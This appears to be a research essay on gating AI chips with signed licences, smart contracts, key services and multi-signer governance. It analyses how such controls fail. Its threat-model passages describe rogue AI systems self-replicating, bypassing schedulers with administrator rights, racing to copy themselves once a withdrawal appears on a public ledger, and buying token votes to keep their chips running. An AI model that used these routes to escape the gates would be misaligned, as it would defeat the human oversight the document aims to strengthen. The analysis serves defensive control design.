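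Numbering the weeks prevents simple reuse:

1. The three international bodies sign a message that contains only the week's number, for example 214.
2. The chip checks the signatures and compares the number with the highest one in its permanent memory.
3. If 214 is higher, the chip records it and then sets its allowance to one week's work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it receives a higher number.

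The chip rejects a second copy of message 214 because it only accepts a message numbered higher than the last one it accepted. Each accepted message resets the chip's allowance to a week instead of adding a week to what is left, so an owner gains nothing by loading several messages at once.

The permanent memory could consist of write-once elements called antifuses. Petrie estimates that a security block using daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 of them. Weekly numbers would need about 260, and hourly numbers nearly 44,000. Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable that voltage source. The chip should therefore confirm that the new number is in memory before it grants any allowance.

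The numbered scheme lets owners save up unused weeks, which is a serious flaw. Suppose an owner loads message 204 onto a new chip, uses up that week's allowance, and stores the chip for ten weeks while collecting messages 205 to 214. The signers then stop signing because a dangerous AI system has appeared. The owner can load the saved messages in order and run the chip for ten weeks during the shutdown. A chip that had spent a year in storage could run through the first year of the pause Buterin wants. Anyone could do this, because the messages are public.

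The chip could require an unbroken sequence, accepting message 205 only while it was still running on message 204. After a gap or a power cut, it would issue a nonce and wait for a signed reply with the current week's number. This would stop an owner from saving up weeks of authorization while a chip is in storage. But the signers could refuse to reply to a particular chip, so they could block individual chips that had restarted instead of having to authorize all of them or none.

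A public ledger could solve this problem. Anybody could publish the restarting chip's nonce on it, and the chip would use a light client or a proof to check the block containing the nonce. The block's timestamp would give the chip a recent date, so it could reject messages from earlier weeks. The signers would not have to deal with the chip individually. A time server could do the same job, but only if everybody trusted its operator.

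### How long a withdrawal takes

If the withdrawal goes through the ledger, the revocation delay is

D = d + f + r,

where d is the time needed to turn the decision into a signed entry, f is the time to finality, and r is the remaining life of the last licence issued before the withdrawal became final. Slow delivery or saved permissions would add to this. If a licence counts operations rather than time, an owner can also stretch r by running the chip slowly, although the chip would do no extra work.

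Ethereum's finality takes two voting rounds, each with 32 slots of 12 seconds, so f is at least 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. Ben Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality, puts the average at 960 seconds (16 minutes) because an entry waits half a round on average before voting starts. Generating a zero-knowledge proof could add several minutes. The developers aim to reduce finality to about 10 seconds. The first step might come in 2027, but its design is unfinished.

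Regulators can stop chips before a ledger entry is final. Edgington describes a rule that can confirm a block in about 13 seconds under good conditions, though without finality's full guarantees. Signers could stop renewing licences once a block is confirmed this way, and resume if the entry was later reversed. Under Buterin's scheme, signers could stop the chips without publishing anything, so the delay would be only r.

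Suppose a data centre discovers a rogue system at noon on a Wednesday, and the regulators decide at once to withdraw permission. Collecting signatures takes 30 minutes and finality takes another 16, so the withdrawal is final at 12:46. Hourly licences begin on the hour, daily ones at midnight, and weekly ones at the start of Monday. The last column of the table describes a different event, in which the ledger fails at noon that Wednesday and no chip can renew its licence for three days.

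| Licence life | Delay if all chips renew together | Longest delay if chips renew at different times | Lost computing time in the outage, if all renew together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | 1 hour 46 minutes | About 71 hours |
| One day | 12 hours | 24 hours 46 minutes | About 60 hours |
| One week | 4.5 days | 7 days 46 minutes | None |

The length of a licence matters because AI systems can copy themselves quickly. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests. At that rate, a system making one copy at a time could make one or two before an hourly licence expired, 12 to 24 before a daily one did, and 108 to 216 before a weekly one did.

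Weekly licences survive this outage only because the ledger recovers before the next renewal. A three-day outage starting at a random time would have a three-in-seven chance of covering a weekly renewal. If it started at noon on Saturday, the chips would be off for about 36 hours.

Renewing early removes the element of luck but slows withdrawal. If a licence lasts L hours and the signers renew it every R hours, a chip always has between L − R and L hours left. It can survive any outage shorter than L − R, but a withdrawal can take up to L. To survive a 72-hour outage with hourly renewals, chips need licences of at least 73 hours, and a withdrawal would then take more than 72 hours to stop them. No renewal schedule avoids this trade-off, because a chip that receives nothing can't distinguish a withdrawn permission from an outage of the ledger or the signers.

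How much tolerance for outages a gate needs depends on the ledger. Allen and colleagues report that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other blockchains have had repeated ones. Ethereum can keep adding blocks when finality stalls, but a gate that required finality would treat the stall as an outage.

If the chips accept ordinary licences, the signers could issue emergency licences without the ledger during an outage. Chips that must read the ledger could not use them. Allowing emergency licences would also give an attacker a reason to cause an outage, because the signers could then issue licences that nobody else could see.

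How long a licence should last depends on what the gate is for. Hourly licences with an emergency procedure suit a gate meant to catch a rogue system that spreads within hours, if the ledger is reliable and somebody is always available to sign. Weekly licences would be better for a worldwide pause lasting a year or two, because a week's delay would do it little harm. Saved permissions would threaten such a pause much more than the delay would.

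## What can be gated with the hardware already in use?

Regulators who want a gate before new chip circuits arrive would have to put the check in the software around the chips. The scheduler, the program that assigns machines to users, could require a smart contract's approval before starting each job. Alternatively, developers could encrypt their models and have a key service release the decryption key only to software on a smart contract's list. Companies already sell such key services, but to protect secrets, not to contain rogue AI systems. Researchers have built and measured smart contracts that make decisions similar to job approval, but in digital libraries, supply chains and telecoms rather than on AI clusters.

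### Asking a contract before each job

On a shared cluster, users normally submit jobs to a scheduler instead of starting programs directly on the machines. Slurm, a common scheduler, accepts instructions over a network from software that presents a valid signed token. *Astronomical source finding services for the CIRASA visual analytic platform* (2021) describes a service that submits, tracks and cancels jobs on outside clusters this way. *Building the Palmetto API* (2026) describes a layer that adds finer-grained permissions in front of the same interface, without using a ledger. A gateway in the same position could check a smart contract for authorization before passing a job to Slurm.

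Suppose a research team wants 64 of a data centre's 1,000 chips for six hours:

1. The team signs a request that gives its identity, the number of chips and the duration.
2. The gateway sends the request to the contract, which checks that the team has a current approval and that 64 chips fit within the quota, and then reserves them.
3. The gateway issues a token that is valid for ten minutes and for this job only.
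4. The scheduler checks the token and starts the job.
5. The gateway records on the ledger which machines are running the job and when it began.
6. If the regulators withdraw the team's approval, the contract refuses its next request, and the gateway tells the scheduler to cancel the job already running.

The contract must check the quota and reserve the chips in a single transaction. If it only checked the quota, two teams requesting the last 64 chips at the same moment would both be approved. The job therefore has to wait for the ledger to accept a new entry, which takes longer than a lookup. Cancelling a job needs a separate step because the scheduler checks the token only once. Without that step, a job that started with a ten-minute token would run for the full six hours.

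The gateway could instead require a running job to keep proving its permission. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes the trade-off for access systems in general. Checking every request with the issuer makes withdrawal of permission immediate but slows everything down, while using short-lived tokens adds more overhead the sooner they expire. For AI jobs that run for hours, a check every few minutes would add almost no overhead.

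### Delay and cost in measured systems

Permissioned ledgers are fast enough to authorize access to computing power. *Distributed Attribute-Based Access Control System Using a Permissioned Blockchain* (2020) tested a design for digital libraries on Hyperledger Fabric, widely used software for running permissioned ledgers. Contracts on the ledger stored the access policies and decided whether to grant each request, and ordinary software outside the ledger enforced those decisions. The system handled 10,000 access requests with an average delay of 0.54 seconds.

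*Combining ID's, Attributes, and Policies in Hyperledger Fabric* (2022) measured a contract that checks attributes in a user's certificate, such as an employer or a role. A call that checked nothing took 0.04 seconds on average, at 102.1 transactions a second, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of attributes checked. Hourly approvals for all 1,000 chips would require only about 0.28 requests a second. Real checks would be slower than the empty call, but even if they were a hundred times slower, the system could handle that load.

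Performance depends on how the members configure the ledger. In *Performance Modeling and Evaluation of Hyperledger Fabric*, Melo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) found that block size and heavy traffic could cut throughput by 70% and increase delay by 1,500%. That increase would turn 0.54 seconds into just under nine seconds, which hardly matters to someone about to use 64 chips for six hours. Checking a list of withdrawn permissions also takes little time. *ICBAC* (2026), a Fabric system for supply chains, includes such a list, and its lookups were only slightly slower than those of comparable systems.

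Ethereum is slower. In *An Empirical Smart Contracts Latency Analysis on Ethereum Blockchain*, Javed and Mangues-Bafalluy (2025) tested contracts through which telecom operators lease capacity to one another, sending transactions in batches of 2 to 50 on Sepolia, a public test version of Ethereum. Median delays ranged from 10.9 to 24.7 seconds, and 86% of transactions went through within 30 seconds. Javed and Mangues-Bafalluy describe these transactions as final, but these times can only refer to entry into a block, because finality on Ethereum takes about 16 minutes on average. A scheduler could reasonably start the job after 30 seconds and cancel it if the approval later disappeared, since a few minutes of computing does little harm.

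Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, which rises with the amount of computation and with demand. The experiment doesn't show what operators would pay, because currency on the test network is worthless. Javed and Mangues-Bafalluy found that a higher fee shortened the wait mainly for simple contracts. For more complex ones, crowded blocks affected the wait more than the fee did. Fabric's members typically pay no fee per transaction, but they pay for the servers and staff.

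None of these systems controlled AI chips. The closest is a prototype in *Distributed Ledger Technologies for Managing Heterogenous Computing Systems at the Edge* (2022). Its Fabric contract compares the delay and spare capacity of several computers and assigns a task to one of them. The prototype worked over 4G mobile connections. But the contract only distributes work among participating machines, and nothing in the design prevents a machine from doing other work.

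### Going around the scheduler

An administrator can log in to a machine and start a program without using the scheduler. The contract then receives no request, and the ledger shows the chips as idle. An administrator can also switch off the check in the scheduler's settings, or forge a token. The CIRASA service's tokens use HS256, a method in which the same secret key creates and checks tokens. Anyone who can read the key on the scheduler can issue tokens without the contract's approval. Public-key signatures would remove that weakness, but an administrator could still bypass the scheduler or switch off its check.

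A scheduler gate restricts an operator's users but not the operator. It would stop a rogue AI agent with an ordinary account from taking more chips than its quota allows, but not one that had gained administrator rights. An electricity meter that administrators couldn't control might reveal that supposedly idle chips were busy, but someone would still have to stop the work.

### Releasing keys only to listed software

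A key gate relies on encryption instead of an administrator's cooperation. The developer encrypts a model's weights, which can't be used until a key service supplies the key. To run the model, a machine starts a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that can hold a whole operating system, and the processor signs a report of what it has loaded. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes an open-source system that adds a smart contract to this arrangement. The project lists OpenRouter and NEAR AI, two companies that provide access to AI models, as production users.

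Phala, the company where Zhou, Wang and Yin work, rents out servers that use the system. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes what happens when a server starts. The key service, which runs in its own trusted execution environment, first verifies the processor's report. It then reads a contract on Ethereum or on Base, another public ledger. The software's fingerprint must be on the contract's list, and the server must be on a second list unless the contract's owner has chosen to accept any server. If the checks pass, the key service sends the keys.

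A dishonest program can't simply report an approved fingerprint. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* explains that the processor keeps its measurements in registers that software can add to but not reset, and dstack records the application's fingerprint there before the keys arrive.

The fingerprint is a hash of a configuration file, so it identifies the software only as precisely as the file does. dstack's sample configuration specifies the "latest" version of a program that serves AI models. When the program's publisher releases a new version under that label, the file and its fingerprint stay the same. The sample also identifies the AI model only by name. A gate would need the file to include a hash of every program and of the model's weights. Lit Protocol, a company that manages cryptographic keys for software developers, already pins its programs by hash.

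### Who can change the list

The contract's owner decides which software can receive keys. The first owner is whoever set up the application, using a single cryptocurrency wallet, but they can hand control to a group. Phala can't change the list of software allowed to receive keys for a customer's application.

Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* describes a live example. Two of four signers must approve any change to the software list, and approved changes take effect without a waiting period. Lit controls all four keys, so the arrangement protects customers against one dishonest employee but not against the company. According to Lit Protocol, Phala's signers control a separate list of permitted operating systems, and a server must satisfy both lists. Nine regulators could own a contract in the same way today and require five signatures for each change.

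The existing rules are designed to prevent secret changes, so they are poorly suited to emergencies. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, a two-thirds majority, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before any change takes effect. Nobody can skip the delay, even to remove software found to be dangerous. During a 48-hour delay, a rogue system that copied itself as fast as those in Air and colleagues' tests could make 48 to 96 copies. If the contract accepted any server, each copy would still receive its keys. Regulators would want slow approvals and fast removals, although a mistaken removal would then take days to reverse.

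Removing a fingerprint also has no immediate effect on a server that is already running, because the server received its keys when it started. Revocation therefore takes effect only at the next restart, which could be months away. Regulators could shorten this delay by listing only programs that erase their keys every hour and request them again. The fingerprint would confirm that the program contained this rule, because an operator couldn't remove the rule without changing the fingerprint.

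The key service also has weak points. It reads the contract through ledger nodes run by outside companies, and Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* warns that these companies may supply old or false data. The document recommends consulting several of them, but this fails if all of them are compromised. The service also derives all its other keys from one root key. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that splits this key among several servers, but Phala's documentation still lists the split as a future plan and calls the root key a single point of trust.

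### Are the GPUs covered?

Only recent chips can take part. Red Hat (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell, as supporting confidential computing, with Rubin to follow. Air and colleagues ran a self-replicating model on an A100, which is older than all of these.

dstack can run models on confidential H100 and Blackwell GPUs, but the checks that Phala describes before the release of a key concern the server's main processor and its software. They don't include the GPU. A customer who wants proof about the GPU runs Nvidia's verification tool inside the rented machine, as Phala instructs. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives its customers similar instructions. The tool tells a customer that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode, but it doesn't make the GPU turn anybody away. Customers who use AI models through Phala's gateway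 get less, because Phala explains that the gateway's attestation report describes the gateway and not every machine behind it.

Systems without a ledger go further. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a design in which the machine sends evidence from its main processor and GPU to a remote verifier, which releases the secret only if the evidence passes. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service that uses the same combination of confidential processor and attested GPU to hide customers' prompts even from Cohere, which develops and runs AI models. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard format for joint processor and GPU attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

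Adding the GPU check to a contract-governed key service looks like ordinary engineering. The listed software could itself run Nvidia's tool and refuse to load the model if the GPU failed the check. But this might also let Nvidia block a release that five regulators had approved, if the gate depended on Nvidia's verification service. Intel's attestation service, for example, sends GPU evidence to that Nvidia service.

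### Guarding a secret and guarding a chip

Withholding a key doesn't stop a chip from running. When Lit's key service rejects a server's software, the server still boots, but it can't serve customers without the keys. Its owner could still use it to run any program that doesn't need them. An owner can also leave confidential computing switched off and never contact the key service.

Against a rogue system, a key gate would work much like the proposed flexHEG rule that only approved devices may decrypt a model's weights. It could keep a stolen proprietary model from running on a rented machine, but it would not stop an open model or an agent that stays on approved machines. An intruder who broke into an approved data centre might still not get the proprietary model, because Nvidia's design treats the host's operating system and the cloud provider as untrusted and keeps the decrypted model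 away from both.

This protection works only if no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. Developers handle weights constantly while they train and test a model, and an agent working inside the company might reach an unencrypted copy. If that copy leaked, regulators couldn't withdraw it.

The hardware is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had used physical access to defeat the protections behind attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors. Both companies responded that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. Zhou and colleagues assume that individual machines will sometimes fail, and plan to respond by replacing the keys and moving to sound hardware, but they acknowledge that a break may be hard to detect. New keys also can't protect weights that an attacker has already decrypted.

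### Ordinary access control and identity checks

Cloud companies already do most of what a scheduler gate would do, such as issuing short-lived tokens and keeping logs, but they use their own databases. For a single company, a contract would add a record that the company couldn't quietly rewrite and a rule that it couldn't change alone. Its administrators could still bypass both.

Access control can identify an account, but establishing who is behind it requires a customer identity check. Cloud companies commonly ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number, and make them apply for a higher limit before they can rent many GPUs. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. A smart contract can't examine a passport or call a company's director,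 so it can only store the result of a check, for example that one cloud company verified a customer on a certain date. Segat's design likewise leaves identity checks to a procedure outside the ledger.

### Lists shared by several operators

A ledger is more useful when several companies need to act on one another's decisions. Suppose nine cloud companies want to accept one another's software credentials. Under the method that Google introduced in 2021 and other cloud companies have adopted, each company registers every outside issuer separately, so the nine would need 9 × 8 = 72 registrations. If a thief stole one company's signing key, the other eight would each have to remove that company, whereas a shared list would need only one change.

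The companies could appoint somebody to keep the list. eduGAIN, which lets universities accept one another's logins, has a central operator that collects and distributes its members' details. Italy's digital identity wallet relies on a national authority that every participant trusts in advance. Segat proposes a ledger for organisations that share no such authority. It would record who belongs to the group, their public keys, and which services they trust to check attestation reports. These records rarely change, so members could keep local copies instead of consulting the ledger each time a program asked for access. Segat hasn't built the system, but plans to test the ledger against an ordinary web server that does the same job.

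A joint revocation list for customers would be more directly useful against rogue AI. If one company closed an account after finding that a rogue system was behind it, the system could open another with a competitor within the hour. A shared list would warn all nine companies. Keeping it on a ledger would prevent any one company from secretly deleting an entry to win back a large customer, or from hiding an entry from its rivals. The contract would also need protection against false accusations, since a company could use the list to harm a competitor's customers. Requiring a second company to confirm each entry would help, but would cause some delay.

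The list would have to identify people without exposing them. Hashing their passport numbers is not enough, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a computer could hash them all within minutes and look for matches. The companies could mix a shared secret into each hash, which would hide people's identities from outsiders but not from the companies themselves.

Each company would also need to refresh its copy of the list often. *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (2025) points out that storing a credential's status locally speeds up access but leaves a period in which a revoked credential still works. If the companies refreshed their copies every ten minutes, a rogue system would have up to ten minutes to rent machines elsewhere, and the companies would then have to cancel those rentals as well as refuse new ones.

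A rogue system could avoid the list by using a new name, so the list depends on reliable identity checks. Lui and colleagues warn that decentralised systems can be easier to attack when some participants are less well protected than others. If the nine companies accepted one another's identity checks, a rogue system would need to pass only the weakest one.

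## Who should be able to grant and withdraw permission?

The people or institutions that sign permissions for AI chips can approve something they should have refused, because somebody has hacked, bribed or threatened them, or fail to approve something they should have allowed. A rule that guards well against one of these failures often guards badly against the other, so the number of signers and how many of them must agree matter as much as who they are.

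### How many must agree

If k of n signers must agree, an attacker has to control k of them to forge a permission. Blocking a permission takes n − k + 1 absences or refusals, because only k − 1 willing signers then remain. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any given signer when a decision is due, each signer separately has a 5% chance of being out of reach, and one signer's troubles have no connection with another's. If three signers must all agree, the chance of a forgery is 0.05³, or about 0.01%, but the chance of a blockage is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If any five of nine can agree, forging and blocking both take five failures, and the chance of exactly five is

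126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five signers from nine. Six or more failures add almost nothing.

| Rule | Signers needed to forge | Signers needed to block | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
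| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.000003% | 0.8% |

The 5% is illustrative and probably too high for a well-run organisation. But small risks add up when signers must renew permissions regularly. Buterin's scheme in *d/acc* needs all three bodies' signatures every week, so a 14% chance of blockage would mean about seven missed weeks a year. To miss only one week a decade, each body could fail only once in 30 years.

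The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) ran into this problem in 2025, when it held an online election whose result could be decrypted only by its three trustees acting together. The association wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding, according to its announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. One trustee then lost his key, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It immediately held a new one. According to heise online's *WTF*, two of the three keys will be enough from now on. Under the table's assumptions, that change cuts the chance of a blockage from 14% to 0.7% but raises the chance of an abuse from 0.01% to 0.7%.

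### When signers fail together

The low chance of forgery that the table gives for five of nine assumes that the signers fail independently. If all nine use the same signing software, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker knows of a flaw in it, the chance of a forgery rises to just over 1%, about 300 times the table's figure. A shared supplier of signing hardware creates the same risk. Signers can also be linked politically. If five of the nine regulators answer to governments in one alliance, and its leading member can tell them how to vote, that member alone decides the outcome.

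In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted a group of people who help control a master key that protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, had deliberately spread these people around the world. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the trusted representatives normally meet at a secure site, where they use the key to produce three months of signatures. Activating the key takes three of seven officers' credentials, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

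By April 2020, the representatives could not safely meet. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony, checks on signed addresses would start to fail in July. Four representatives therefore sent ICANN the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, and its staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Three credentials are enough to activate the master key, so one organisation's employees now had access to enough of them to activate it. ICANN did this openly, with its board's approval and a live broadcast. The Register (2020) explained that the staff also produced signatures to cover nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next proper ceremony could take place.

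Signing permissions ahead of time suits domain names, where the aim is to keep the system running, but it would be dangerous for a gate on AI chips. Nine months of weekly permissions would be 39 messages, and whoever stored them could keep the world's AI chips running through a pause that the signers had since ordered. The signers would need an emergency plan that avoids both stockpiling permissions and giving one organisation enough keys to sign alone.

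### Signers who don't answer

Ansari doesn't specify what a shared-approval system should do when a signer doesn't respond. Treating silence as refusal is safer against a rogue system, but when all three signers must approve, one broken computer can block approval for everyone. Treating silence as consent would let an attacker gain a signer's approval by cutting the signer's internet connection.

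Giving each signer a deputy works better than accepting any two of three signatures. Suppose each of three signers has a deputy with a separate key, and one person from each pair must sign. Suppose also that each of the six people independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable and a 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker. Both members of a pair are then unreachable only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of a blockage falls from 14% without deputies to about 0.75%. An attacker has twice as many targets but must still control someone in every pair, which has about a 0.09% chance of happening. This is about as reliable as two of three, and forgery is about one-eighth as likely. The advantage shrinks if deputies share an office and a boss with the people they replace.

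The speed of signing also limits who can take part. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an AI's commands against signed rules before any machine carries them out. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring M of N authorised people to sign each change to the rules, and compare this to a parliamentary majority vote. The signers keep their private keys on USB devices and use offline terminals that can stay switched off between signings. Wang and colleagues built a prototype, but it does not control AI chips.

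Their procedure would work for a new rule or a quarterly quota. A server acting under those decisions would have to issue hourly licences. The signers would need a way to check that the server was following the decisions, since the chips would accept licences signed with its key.

### Candidates for the job

A single national regulator would be the simplest choice. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects that companies might eventually need a regulator's approval before very large training runs, as they already do before rocket launches. A regulator can act quickly, and courts can review what it does. But its government can order the regulator to exempt the army, and other countries have little reason to let it control their chips.

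A group of states could cover more of the world. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the countries that dominate the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted international safeguards, and could eventually require several parties to approve a training run before the chips would start it. Because these countries supply the chips, they could also decide whose keys went into them.

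Belfield acknowledges that critics could see this as an unfair divide between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and countries that are not, a complaint already made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement might also antagonise China. Belfield replies that US export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and the agreement would offer a way to regain access. This is a fair defence of the agreement as trade policy, but it is weaker as a defence of a permanent switch, because a country that bought the chips would still depend on its suppliers' approval after paying for them.

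International bodies would be more acceptable to countries outside the alliance. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor national regulators. Building such institutions could take years or decades. An international body would also need funding from its members and a host country, so its independence would depend on whether a large funder or the host could pressure the staff who hold the keys.

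AI companies know their own systems best and could respond within minutes, but they lose money whenever their chips stop. Allen and colleagues observe that several have adopted forms of corporate governance meant to serve the public, but that these have proved vulnerable to pressure from powerful backers, such as suppliers of their computing infrastructure. A company should be able to request a halt to its own chips, but giving it a veto over such a halt would be unwise, because the rogue system may be inside its own network.

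A permissioned consortium could combine these candidates. Suppose four governments, two international bodies, two companies and a university each hold one of nine seats, and any five members can sign a permission. No category could forge a permission alone, although the four governments would need only one ally. The consortium would also need rules for admitting and expelling members, and whoever controlled those rules could eventually control the five signatures needed.

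### Votes for sale

Some blockchain communities, called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), let anyone who holds their tokens vote, usually in proportion to the number held. Allen and colleagues report that DAOs have run systems worth billions of dollars in this way for over a decade. They also describe persistent problems: wealthy holders dominate, people can buy votes, and turnout is often low. If only 10% of tokens are used in a vote, the holders of just over 5% can decide it. Holders can delegate their votes to representatives, which increases participation but gives great power to a few prominent delegates. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, add that people without tokens have no say. If DAOs controlled AI chips, that would include most of the people a rogue AI system might harm.

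Some DAOs have tried to reduce the influence of the rich through quadratic voting, in which voting power grows with the square root of a holding, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes. But a holder who secretly divides them equally among 100 accounts gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in total. The vote on an AI agent's computing budget that Chandra and colleagues propose has the same weakness if one person can use several accounts. In their example, a lone opponent with 36 units loses by 100 to 36. By splitting those units equally among four accounts, the opponent could reach (4 × √9)² = 144 and win. Other DAOs give more power to people who have held their tokens longer, but this makes it harder to change course quickly in an emergency.

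A worse flaw of token voting as a defence against rogue AI is that software can own tokens. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing, and reproduce when the market value of those tokens passes a threshold. An agent like this could buy votes to keep its own chips running. Companies that rent out GPUs would also have a reason to buy votes for lenient rules.

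Many DAOs have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud or a takeover. A gate with such a council would again depend on k of n named signers in the most important cases.

### Changing the rules

Signers need a procedure for changing the rules that chips enforce, as well as one for approving individual requests. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, gives the most detailed procedure for changing the rules, designed for states that jointly govern chips with guarantee processors. Every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign any new version of the rules. Each version expires after a fixed time, for example three months, and a chip without a valid version locks down. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

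With three approvers, a change would therefore need three signatures but an extension only two. On the 5% assumptions, changes would often stall, but the chips would rarely stop as a result. Tightening the rules would be difficult, however, because every approver must agree. Aarne and Petrie point out that the approver most willing to take risks effectively sets the limit for everyone. Buterin's weekly signature also requires three of three, but it has the opposite effect. The chips stop if any body refuses to sign, so the most cautious one sets the limit.

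Aarne and Petrie also consider letting k of n votes change the rules. The other states could then slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, or force that state to share its technology, unless it had enough votes to block the change. Blocking a change would take n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie say n − k, which is one too few because the other states would still have k. They expect major states to demand a veto because of this risk. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

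Approvers could abuse the power to extend old rules. Suppose all three sign a strict new version, and two of them then secretly sign an extension of the old one for their own data centres. Their chips could not detect that stricter rules existed. Inspectors could have every chip report its version, but a government might claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research. Requiring publication on a ledger would at least make the extension visible.

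Chips could also fall back on basic permissions instead of locking down. Small groups of chips could run anything, and larger groups could keep running models that the approvers had already judged safe. A dispute would then interrupt AI research without shutting down a hospital's software. This would be technically difficult in early versions, and a small rogue system could keep running under the permission meant for small users.

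### A switch over the world's chips

Whoever can stop AI chips can also threaten the people who depend on them. A government that controlled the licences for another country's chips could hint before trade talks that renewals might be late. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown, which would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. Some proposals would divide the power among several jurisdictions, but nobody has designed one in detail. Buterin argues that the ability to pause chips would do developers little harm until somebody used it. That is true of lost computing, but the threat of a pause could still put pressure on developers.

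Aarne and Petrie mention a simple protection against abuse of the switch, in which a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. All of those states would then have to cooperate to shut anyone down. With three states, this is the one-of-three rule in the table. It nearly eliminates wrongful shutdowns, but it also lets an attacker who controls a single signer keep a rogue system running.

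Buterin proposes to address coercion with an all-or-nothing signature. If published, it would prevent a secret exemption for militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. But an army could order chips without the lock. Buterin expects random inspections to verify the scheme, so armies would have to let inspectors into their data centres, a political concession that a signature can't enforce.

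All-or-nothing permission also makes a deadlock more harmful, because one unresolved dispute would stop every chip in the scheme. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a body backed mainly by countries with few chips could threaten a shutdown that would do little harm to its backers. In an emergency, a shutdown would also stop AI systems that defenders were using to find and repair the damage.

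If all three signatures are required, the signer without military ties in Buterin's proposal could refuse to sign if armies were using AI recklessly, although this would stop civilian use too. If the designers switched to requiring only two of the three signatures to avoid blockages, as the IACR did, the other two bodies could sign without it. The designers could instead require the civilian body's signature plus one of the others, but its absence alone would again stop everything.

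Vetoes protect a state from rules that its rivals write against it. They would be most dangerous if held by a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a state could refuse to sign any repair and remain the only one free of the rules. If it could also block extensions, it could shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority extend the old rules, but this doesn't fix the broken locks.

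Publishing every decision would expose favouritism and contradictory permissions, but it would not help deadlocked signers agree. In an emergency, a rogue AI system that can read the public ledger would learn of a withdrawal before its current licence ran out, and could use the remaining time to copy itself elsewhere. If chips stop by default when their licences expire, the signers could stop renewing them and publish their reasons afterwards. The signers would also have to decide whether to publish who voted for what. Names would help the public hold signers to account, but would also help anyone trying to bribe or threaten them. Some DAOs have introduced private voting partly for that reason.

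Emergencies might justify a separate rule for short pauses. For example, any two of nine signers could halt a data centre for 24 hours, while a longer halt would need five. Two signers would almost always be available, but on the 5% assumptions an attacker would have about a 7% chance of controlling at least two and so being able to cause a false alarm. Limiting how often each signer could call a pause would keep an attacker from repeating it every day.

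Any such arrangement also needs a way to remove signers who abuse their power. Hu and Rong argue that rules built into technology need legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination to avoid becoming unaccountable rule by technicians. They cite Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that obscures where money came from. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. Likewise, if the gate's contract had no procedure for replacing signers, a court could imprison a corrupt signer but not cancel the signer's key. Whoever ran such a procedure would ultimately have more power than the signers.

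Aarne and Petrie may prefer to limit abuse by leaving out the switch. They think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only proved that their owners were following the rules than if chips enforced them. If one state cheated, the others could respond at once without first having to unlock their own chips. Governments would also gain little new power over users. But proving a violation doesn't stop the chips from running, so if a rogue system had taken over a data centre, somebody would still have to regain control of it or cut its power.

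## How could the contract, the keys or the cryptography fail?

Even if the signers are honest and well chosen, authorization depends on a contract to count their approvals, keys that nobody else can use, and cryptography that makes signatures hard to forge. An AI system could attack any of these over a network, without physical access to a chip. A failure could give a rogue system permission or leave nobody able to grant it.

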